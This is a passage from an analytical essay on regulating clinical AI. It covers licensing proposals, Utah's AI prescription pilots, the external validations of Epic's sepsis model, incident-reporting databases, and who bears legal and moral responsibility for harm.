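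Bean's study showed that a model can do very well on written cases and badly with people, which nobody would expect of a doctor. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, lists other faults that a model with excellent test scores may still have, including invented facts, excessive agreement with the user and unpredictable changes in performance. Bressman concludes that a board-style examination is no longer a meaningful benchmark.

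That is a problem for Bergman's median score, which probably excludes few current models. But the framework also requires supervised practice, so the examination can be a first filter, with a pass showing only that a model is worth a trial. Models that fail should not be used with patients.

Examiners also assume that a candidate who answers a question correctly would do so again if it were worded differently. Doctors have bad days, but rewording a question seldom stops them from answering it if they know the answer. A model's accuracy, however, can depend heavily on the required answer format, as the reply to the ChatGPT Health study found. Testers therefore need to ask a model each question many times and in many forms, which is the purpose of the FDA's reliability element.

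Finally, a clinician who passes the examination is the same person who later sees patients, but an AI product used in the clinic may have different instructions from the model that was tested, or its developer may have updated it since.

Examiners can test a model on 100,000 simulated cases, including conditions that most doctors never see, whereas they can examine a doctor for only a few days. They can therefore test directly many abilities that they have to take on trust in a doctor. The ability to test so much is a better reason for competency testing than the resemblance between models and clinicians. It also suggests that the tests should start from the known faults of models instead of copying the human examination.

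According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper allows a language model to mark the answers if it is independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the model being tested. The marking model could share the tested model's weaknesses, though, so human experts would still need to mark a sample.

### The same mistakes in every copy

A model that makes a harmful mistake with 1% of its 2 million patients harms 20,000 people. A thousand doctors with the same error rate and 2,000 patients each would also harm 20,000 in total, or 20 each. The fact that the model harms more people than any one doctor does not by itself show that it is more dangerous. That depends on how the mistakes are distributed.

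Different doctors make partly different mistakes. Suppose two doctors each miss a disease in 1% of the patients who have it, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will miss it in one in 10,000 of those patients, so a second opinion is valuable. A second copy of the same model would tend to repeat the first copy's mistake, so both could miss the disease in almost one in 100. The real difference is smaller, since some cases are hard for every doctor and a model's answers vary somewhat from one run to the next. But a patient who consults the same model through two different apps may not be getting a second opinion.

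The model's mistakes may also be concentrated in particular groups of patients. Suppose one patient in 100 has a kidney problem that changes the safe dose of a drug, and the model always overlooks it. The model would be right for 99% of patients but wrong for everyone in this group. Among a thousand doctors, some would choose the right dose, and a pharmacist might notice the difference. If every clinic used the model, pharmacists would have no differing prescriptions to compare. Testers could find the fault only if they thought to measure results for this group separately.

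Copies also raise the stakes of the licensing decision. A board that wrongly licenses one bad doctor puts 2,000 patients at risk, and over a thousand doctors its mistakes in either direction partly cancel out. If copies of a single model treat the same 2 million patients, the board makes only one decision, so nothing offsets a mistake. If the examiners estimate an error rate of 1% and the true rate is 2%, 20,000 more people are harmed than they expected.

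Using one model everywhere has benefits. Records from 2 million patients can reveal a pattern that no single doctor would see, and one correction can reach every copy, whereas a thousand doctors would each need retraining. But suspending the model would cut off care for 2 million people at once, so a regulator might hesitate to do it, particularly where patients have no other source of care.

A licence for software should therefore be harder to get than a licence for one doctor. Even if the software makes no serious errors in 3,000 test cases, its true rate of serious error could still be as high as about 0.1%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 2,000 people out of 2 million. The board could limit the number of patients at first and raise the limit as evidence accumulates. A doctor's licence needs no such limit, because working hours already restrict how many patients a doctor can see.

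### Objections to a licensing board

In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, a mostly favourable editorial that accompanied Bressman's proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call it a clever thought experiment. They think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools, but that generative models make mistakes much as people do, through gaps in knowledge or lapses of judgement. They see licensing as more flexible than device review and better suited to continuous evaluation. They also raise three difficulties, and the two licensing proposals contain at least partial answers to each.

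The editorial argues that someone would still have to assess a model's potential for harm before anyone used it, so some central regulation would remain. Bressman and colleagues agree and leave that assessment to the FDA, while Bergman's team would give it to the new federal office. If the FDA keeps its role, developers would have to pay for licensing on top of device review.

Rittenberg and colleagues also doubt that bodies modelled on medical boards would have the necessary expertise. Bergman's answer is to set the standards with help from the organisations that oversee residencies, accredit hospitals and certify specialists. These organisations know what good care looks like, but most of their experience is in judging people and institutions. The office would also have to compete with the companies that make the software to hire people who can test it.

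The editorial's other difficulty is deciding who is responsible when an AI system harms someone. Bressman and colleagues would hold the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for riskier or restricted functions, and the developer liable for less risky functions that the system performs with more autonomy. This is at least a clear starting point, and Dattani reports that they expect it to help develop a market for AI insurance.

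The analogy is also weak when it comes to discipline. Fear of losing a licence gives a doctor a reason to be careful, but putting a model on probation or suspending it can deter only the developer, by reducing its income. Ordering a patch is much closer to a product recall than to punishing a doctor.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has let AI do some clinical work without a licensing board. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend particular rules for a company while it tests an AI service. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for people in the state.

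The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms. Although its title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. During that time, the state's licensing division will not enforce the rules on unlicensed practice against the AI's prescription renewals. The division will also not discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. The agreement relaxes some telehealth rules too, including the duty to give patients a medical record. It does not waive privacy law or an injured patient's right to sue.

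The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. Doctronic's software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due. If the answers fit established guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes complicated cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

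The list of permitted drugs has more than 170 entries, and their risks vary widely. It includes the allergy drug cetirizine, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the heart rhythm drug flecainide. Once the software renews prescriptions alone, all of these would be at the autonomous end of the FDA's grid, but wrongly renewing a blood thinner could do far more harm than wrongly renewing an allergy pill. It would make sense to let the software work alone on the safer drugs first.

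Doctors' involvement declines in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards. After that, doctors check a sample of 5% to 10% of renewals each month. These stages resemble the residency in the licensing proposals, and the drug list resembles a scope of practice. However, no outside body examined the software first.

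Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its AI chose the same main diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. Both of the company's founders, one of them its chief executive, co-wrote the study. The study tested the AI on new complaints, whereas renewing a prescription safely depends more on noticing drug interactions and overdue tests. The state had to assume that skill with new complaints would carry over to renewals, which is also the weak step in the argument from examinations.

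The reviews are too few to rule out rare harm. If doctors found no serious error in the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. If they found none in all 1,250, it could still be about 0.24%, which would mean 240 people harmed in every 100,000. The agreement lists several measures, such as how often the doctor agrees with the AI, but sets no score the AI must reach to move to the next stage. It also does not require the reviewing doctors to be independent of Doctronic. If they see the AI's decision first, automation bias will probably make them agree with it more often.

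The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that, about three months after the launch, the state knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as no higher than "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. A doctor was still approving every renewal, so the absence of serious incidents shows little about how the AI would perform alone. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

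### The medical board's call for a halt

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Alan Smith, the board's head, told the Associated Press that its members had learned of the programme from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). They worried about automatic renewals of drugs with side effects or dangerous interactions. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), they also argued that the board was best placed to assess the programme.

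The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The board is advisory, so it could not stop the pilot. Officials invited the board to review the results and comment on future proposals.

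The state was right that the first stage carried little risk. But the board was mainly concerned about the later stages, and the state had not published what result would justify moving to them. A pass mark agreed with the board before the launch would have answered much of the objection and given the state a firmer basis for continuing.

One practical question was how much information the AI has about each patient. A doctor at the patient's usual clinic can look up old test results, while Doctronic depends on the pharmacy database and what the patient remembers. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. It compared the benefits of access with the information that prescribers nationwide normally have when they renew a prescription. This comparison is sensible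 because many doctors renew prescriptions with only a quick look at the record.

Opposition also spread beyond Utah. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, published a letter in which 11 organisations urged the national federation of medical boards to have its members oppose AI renewals pending a review of their legality and safety.

The legal position is uncertain because states regulate the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates devices. Doctronic considers its service medical practice. Bressman argues that the service meets the FDA's own description of a device, and that Utah has let a company choose its own benchmarks and start work before proving itself. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

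### From renewals to new prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually work without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026).

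Nolla Health's acne service is the state's first AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that it starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. Issuing an initial prescription is a larger step than renewing one, because the AI has to make the diagnosis and choose the drug, which a doctor has already done in the case of a renewal. Acne is rarely dangerous, but some acne drugs can seriously harm a developing baby, so the choice of permitted drugs matters more than the mildness of the condition.

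The new round addresses one weakness of the first pilot by including outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). If the evaluators publish error rates for each drug and patient group, Utah could produce better evidence than most device clearances do.

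Other states may make such arrangements permanent. The Associated Press reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states to copy, would create separate licences for AI that gives information and AI that acts alone, and would forbid regulators to use the rules to protect human clinicians' incomes. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, would recognise autonomous clinical AI as a new class of healthcare provider and not as a federally regulated device.

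Bressman and colleagues proposed a very different use of a licence, because they would keep the FDA's review before release. A state cannot exempt a product from federal device law. But if the FDA chose not to enforce that law, as in Utah, the state's licensing test could be the only outside check on the product before patients used it.

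## Where each kind of failure can be caught

Any single check, such as a state licensing test or an FDA review, will catch some kinds of failure and miss others. A medical AI system can fail in at least five ways, and who can notice and who can fix a failure depends on its kind.

### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | Who can see it first | Who can fix it | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in the model | The developer, or a regulator who asks for the right test | The developer | Results from many hospitals that supplied no training data |
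| Mismatch with local patients or equipment | The hospital | The developer by retraining, or the hospital by changing the threshold | Outcomes for the hospital's own patients, by group |
| Fault in integration or workflow | The hospital's technical staff and the clinicians on duty | The hospital, sometimes with the vendor | A log of what went in, what came out, who saw it and when |
| Misuse or over-reliance | The hospital, by comparing many decisions | The hospital and the user | Users' decisions with and without the output, checked against the right answer |
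| Use outside the intended purpose | The user or the hospital | The user and the hospital, or the developer by building in limits | A list of the patients and tasks involved, compared with the label |

A patient whose brain haemorrhage goes undetected suffers the same harm whichever of these caused it, so the hospital has to work backwards to find the cause. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, propose tests that would help, modelled on how hospital physicists check a new scanner. The manufacturer supplies a reference set of cases and the results the software should give. If the installed software gives different results, something is probably wrong with the installation. If it passes, the hospital runs the software on past cases of its own, for which experts have already established the right answers. A poor score suggests that the software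 doesn't suit the local patients or scanners. If the software passes both tests and patients still do badly, staff should look at how they receive and use its output.

A hospital's own test won't always identify the cause of a failure. Because the hospital has only its own patients, it needs another hospital to run the same test before it can tell a local mismatch from a defect that would appear everywhere. Mahmood and colleagues also cite a commercial tool that was less accurate on one hospital's data, and some of its errors there had no known cause.

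Overall accuracy figures can hide use outside the intended purpose. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a tool for adults that staff use on children. If children are 2% of the patients, even very poor results for them will barely change the hospital's average. Comparing patients' ages with the tool's label would reveal the problem immediately.

### How many cases each party needs

Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a tool makes a dangerous error no more than once in 10,000 uses. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of *n* uses in a row without such an error would be 0.9999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. Someone therefore has to check about 30,000 uses and find no dangerous errors.

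A doctor who uses the tool 500 times a year would need 60 years to collect enough cases. A hospital with 5,000 uses a year would need six years, by which time the developer would probably have changed the software. Two hundred such hospitals could do it in about eleven days if they pooled their results. Finding out which outputs were wrong may take much longer, since some diseases take months to become obvious.

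Pooling, by contrast, can hide a problem that affects only one hospital. Suppose 199 hospitals have a sensitivity of 90% and one hospital of the same size has a sensitivity of 60%, perhaps because its scanners are older. The pooled sensitivity is 89.85%, and nobody would investigate a drop of 0.15 percentage points.

The hospital itself could notice a gap this large quite quickly. Twenty patients with the disease would be enough, though too few to measure sensitivity precisely. If the hospital investigates whenever the tool finds 14 or fewer of the 20, it has an 87% chance of catching the problem when the tool's sensitivity is 60%, and about a 1% chance of a false alarm when it is 90%.

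A national registry could apply the same rule if it kept each hospital's results separate. With 200 hospitals, it would flag about two with no real problem by chance, so someone would have to visit or call the flagged hospitals before drawing conclusions. Pooled data are therefore best for finding rare errors that occur everywhere, and local data for finding large errors in one place. Both may miss a rare error that occurs in only one hospital.

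### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors can treat it, but it is hard to recognise early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, built a model that gives each hospital patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it.

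Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts in 6,971 stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

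Much of the gap arose because the two sides defined success differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

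*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this timing matters, using 77,582 stays at the same institution.

| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
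| Only those that also came before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model appeared to perform well when the evaluation could include scores produced after doctors already suspected sepsis. Antibiotic orders were among its inputs, so a doctor who began treating sepsis could raise the score that was supposed to warn of it. The lowest figure is a slightly unfair measure, because a model has less information early in a stay. But the model is meant to give early warning, and it did no better than chance at that.

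Epic objected that the 2021 study had used a hypothetical set-up. In a statement that Jercich quotes, it argued that the low threshold suited a rapid response team, that the hospital needed to tune the model first, and that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The complaint about the threshold is weak. Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan did alert staff at a score of six, within Epic's recommended range of five to eight. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases than the 67% already missed, and the area under the curve does not depend on the threshold.

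Epic had a better point about local differences. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes later research in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Conditions could also change within a hospital. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients. The model's first version therefore had both a design defect and a mismatch with local conditions that varied by hospital.

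### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The company replaced its definition of sepsis with an international one, Sepsis-3. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic also began recommending that the model be trained on each hospital's data before clinical use.

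In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it locally. They set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
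| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, even when the researchers counted only warnings that came before clinicians suspected sepsis. But a threshold that works at Emory would miss many more patients at Michigan, so no manufacturer could print one setting on the label that is right for every hospital. Epic also advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. If those patients are included, the model gave a usable warning for at most about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60% (see the last row). A hospital could reduce this loss by taking blood sooner.

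*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how a hospital can test a model before staff use it. The health system Mass General Brigham trained a new version of a sepsis prediction model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters, then ran it on 198,494 later ones with the scores hidden from staff. Depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used, the area under the curve was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, and the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. A vendor and a hospital using different definitions could therefore honestly report different performance for the same software.

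At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms under Sepsis-3, the model caught 82% of cases. Staff would have had to assess about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a common early step in diagnosing sepsis, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That is still much better than Michigan's result for the old model.

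Hospitals can also make a good model perform worse by muting alerts to reduce the burden on clinicians. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version at three Boston-area hospitals without local training. It achieved 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score. Because clinicians receive alerts hour by hour, the researchers also tested whether each hourly score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. On that test it achieved 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each alarm, the figure fell to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens because early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, cause useful later alerts to be muted.

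Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend the same kind of muting to spare staff from constant alarms. They also found hour-by-hour figures of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon, so the poor result in Boston may be partly due to the lack of local training or to the method. Muting may still be worthwhile, but a hospital should test the model with the muting rule in place, because it will use the two together in patient care.

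Epic told Wong, Currey and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025 and that more than 100 organisations still used the original. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports an average of 0.65 for the sepsis model in a review of outside evaluations, though Epic pointed out that most of those evaluations had tested its first-generation models. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure whether the new version saves lives.

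### Which check could have caught the first version

Product review was the earliest opportunity to catch the failure. A reviewer could have asked Epic to stop using billing codes and to count only the scores from before treatment, and Epic could have answered from stored records before any hospital installed the model. But Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that the tool did not have to undergo FDA review. The current guidance would cover it, though a review would have helped only if the reviewers had questioned the definition. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms, so a reviewer who checked only the calculations would have passed it.

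Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports Singh's argument that Epic deserves more scrutiny because it sells its own models while controlling the platform on which other developers' models run. A hospital that already uses Epic's records system can switch on Epic's model with little effort, and may never compare it with a competitor's.

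Local validation exposed the problem, and a single hospital could have done it. If 7% of stays involve sepsis, as at Michigan, a hospital with 5,000 stays a year sees about 350 cases, enough to notice that the model misses two-thirds of them. Hospitals had been installing the model since 2017, so an accreditor that required this test before use could have exposed the fault years earlier. But the hospital would have needed its own definition of sepsis, because using the vendor's billing codes might have confirmed the vendor's figures. The hospital could turn the model off or change the threshold, but only Epic could rebuild it.

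Credentialing doctors would have helped the least, because doctors couldn't judge an alert they never received. When there were false alarms, STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that doctors tuned out the alerts or hospitals turned them off. Each such response was evidence that the product was failing, but Pew found no formal system for collecting this evidence across sites.

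### When one check weakens another

Later checks can make up for an imperfect one, but how much they help depends on whether their mistakes are independent. If the manufacturer's review, the hospital's test and the user would each miss 10% of errors working alone, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of errors get past all three. In practice, the checks are not fully independent, because people relax when they believe someone else has already looked.

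| Situation | Product review misses | Hospital misses | User misses | Errors that reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| User trusts the earlier checks | 10% | 10% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Hospital also trusts the review and skips its own test | 10% | 100% | 60% | 6% |
| No product review, but a careful hospital and user | 100% | 10% | 10% | 1% |

These figures are invented, but a user who misses 60% is realistic, judging by the mammography experiment with planted wrong suggestions.

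The last two rows show that adding a check can make patients less safe. On these numbers, six times as many errors get through with a reviewed product that nobody tests again as with an unreviewed product that the hospital and its doctors treat with suspicion. Product review is still worth having because it stops most errors before they reach anyone. But a clearance or certificate should state clearly what its issuer did not test, so that nobody takes a CE mark, for example, as proof of local performance.

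Checks can also fail together even when everyone works carefully. If the vendor and the hospital both define sepsis by billing codes, the hospital's test will repeat the vendor's mistake. The hospital's test is more useful if it uses different data and a different definition from the vendor's. A silent trial also keeps the software from influencing the diagnoses that staff will later use to judge it.

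Not every check applies to every failure, either. Product review can't find a muting rule that a hospital has not yet written, so its miss rate for that fault is 100%. If the hospital misses 10% of such errors and the user misses 60%, 6% still reach patients. Before relying on three layers, a hospital should ask how many of them could catch the failure it is worried about.

### Reporting what the checks missed

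Some failures will get past all three checks, and incident reports let the people who notice them tell those who can fix them. The FDA's main database for these reports is MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties.

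Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 AI devices. Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper's text attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but its counts by product category show 82% in the top four categories. Either way, the database contains little or nothing about most AI devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* similarly found 489 reports for 36 devices, or 5.2% of the devices it covered.

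The number of reports about a device doesn't reliably show how safe it is. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers of the two most-reported products may simply be more diligent about reporting. The database also doesn't record how often people used each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports. Ren and colleagues found no report for 826 of 903 AI devices in either MAUDE or a collection of European safety notices. Manufacturers had nonetheless recalled 22 of those 826 devices, just over half of all the recalled devices in the study. They searched by product and company name and may have missed some reports, but the databases gave little warning of many recalls.

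The reports that do exist often lack the details an investigator would need. In the study by Babic and colleagues, none of the reports gave the location of the event, 73% did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Without a location, the FDA can't tell whether a fault is local or general. The categories also fit badly. A reporter must choose malfunction, injury or death, but a model that performs poorly on one group of patients may be working as its developer built it. The database classed two reports as deaths, but both described the death as unrelated to the device.

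People also fail to report harm because they don't connect it with the device or don't know how to report it, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*. The connection is even harder to see when software fails to raise an alarm.

In August 2026 ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, expanded its reporting network to cover AI. Pennic (2026) writes in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* that the network accepts reports of errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI tools used in patient care and AI-enabled devices. It can therefore receive reports about software that the FDA does not review, such as many programs that draft notes from doctor-patient conversations. Reports of near misses are especially useful because one doctor may catch a fault, such as a wrong dose, that another would not.

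ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% confirmed that an AI error had reached a patient or influenced a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether errors had occurred. The survey is small and can't give an error rate, but the 35% figure is the most worrying because these leaders would be expected to know.

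ECRI's network depends on people choosing to report, so it will share some of MAUDE's weaknesses. It would help if each report gave the software version, the threshold, the type of patient, who saw the output and what they did next. A hospital could fill in much of this automatically from its logs. ECRI could then ask other hospitals with the same version to search their own logs for the same error and count how often it occurred. If many hospitals find it, the developer has a defect to fix, but if only one does, that hospital should check its settings and its patients.

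## Who answers for harm when several parties each did part of the checking

Logs and incident reports can show how an AI error reached a patient, but they don't settle who should answer for it, partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

Suppose a hospital technician changes a scanner setting, and the scanner starts sending the wrong images to a program that looks for brain haemorrhages. The program misses a bleed. The technician caused the harm, but the manager who cancelled the usual test after such changes may deserve the blame. The hospital or its insurer may owe the patient compensation. The vendor may be partly responsible for preventing a repeat, because it could make the program reject unsuitable images.

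Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) complain in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people debating AI seldom specify which kind of responsibility they mean. They warn that when people can escape blame, they have less reason to prevent the next accident and victims are less likely to be compensated. But compensation doesn't always require blame, because an insurer can pay a victim when nobody did anything wrong.

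### How blame gets lost or misplaced

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. Suppose a vendor suggests muting repeated sepsis alerts, a hospital committee agrees, an analyst sets the muting period to eight hours, and a nurse relies on the absence of alerts. A patient deteriorates during those eight hours. All four parties contributed, but no single mistake seems as serious as the result.

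Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks we can still identify more individuals as responsible than people usually suppose. On the standard view, a person is responsible for an outcome if their act or omission helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The analyst might say that any other analyst would have chosen the same setting. Thompson rejects this excuse because everyone else could use it too, and then nobody would be responsible. Negligent ignorance is no excuse either. Describing the failure narrowly also helps, because someone probably had the job of testing the muting rule even if nobody may be fully responsible for the patient's death.

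The "responsibility gap" is a different problem. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that people can fairly answer only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by supplying a manual that describes what the machine will do. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither can predict its behaviour, so neither can fairly be blamed. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its programmer has made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient diagnosed with cancer may find that the programmer made a sensible choice and that no expert was there to check the result.

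*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) replies that no such gap exists, because current AI systems are not agents. The designer answers for the system's design and performance, and the doctor answers for acting on its output. Harm to a patient that nobody could have foreseen is like an unexpected allergic reaction to a drug. This is a good reply about duties, especially when the developer stops the model learning before sale. But a patient who has such a reaction also has nobody to blame. Both sides therefore accept that some injuries may be nobody's fault, and someone still has to decide who bears the cost.

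*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on someone who had little control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of Elish's examples, news reports concentrated on the operators' mistakes, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Something similar would happen in medicine if a hospital bought an AI system to read scans, halved the time radiologists have for each scan, and then blamed the radiologist who signed a wrong report.

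These problems need different remedies. With many hands, blame is spread across several parties, so investigators need good records and a named owner for each task. A responsibility gap leaves nobody at fault, so the patient needs a source of compensation that doesn't depend on fault. In a moral crumple zone, people blame someone too easily, so investigators should look at who set that person's workload and chose what the screen showed.

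### A claim against the developer

In a hypothetical case, a man arrives at a US emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. The hospital's AI program does not flag his scan, the radiologist reads it as normal, and the hospital sends him home. He has a brain haemorrhage that leaves him disabled. To win damages for negligence, he must show that a defendant owed him a duty of care, fell below the required standard and thereby caused his injury.

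His claim against the developer depends partly on how the program reached the market. Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. A successful lawsuit under state law can count as such a requirement.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) concerned Lora Lohr, who needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared one of the pacemaker's parts under 510(k) as substantially equivalent to earlier devices, but had told the manufacturer not to treat this as an endorsement of the part's safety. According to figures from 1987, a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. The Court let Lohr's claims go ahead because the FDA had judged equivalence and had not set safety requirements specific to that device.

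Premarket approval can protect a manufacturer from some liability claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a balloon catheter that had burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The FDA had approved the catheter after a full safety review and required the manufacturer to keep to the approved design. The Court held that this approval barred state-law claims that the device was unsafe or ineffective. A patient can still bring a state-law claim that a manufacturer broke the federal requirements, because a state duty that matches them adds no new requirement.

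Riegel's doctor had also used the catheter in a type of artery that its label advised against, and had inflated it to ten atmospheres, two above its limit. When approval protects the manufacturer, a patient has more reason to sue the doctor.

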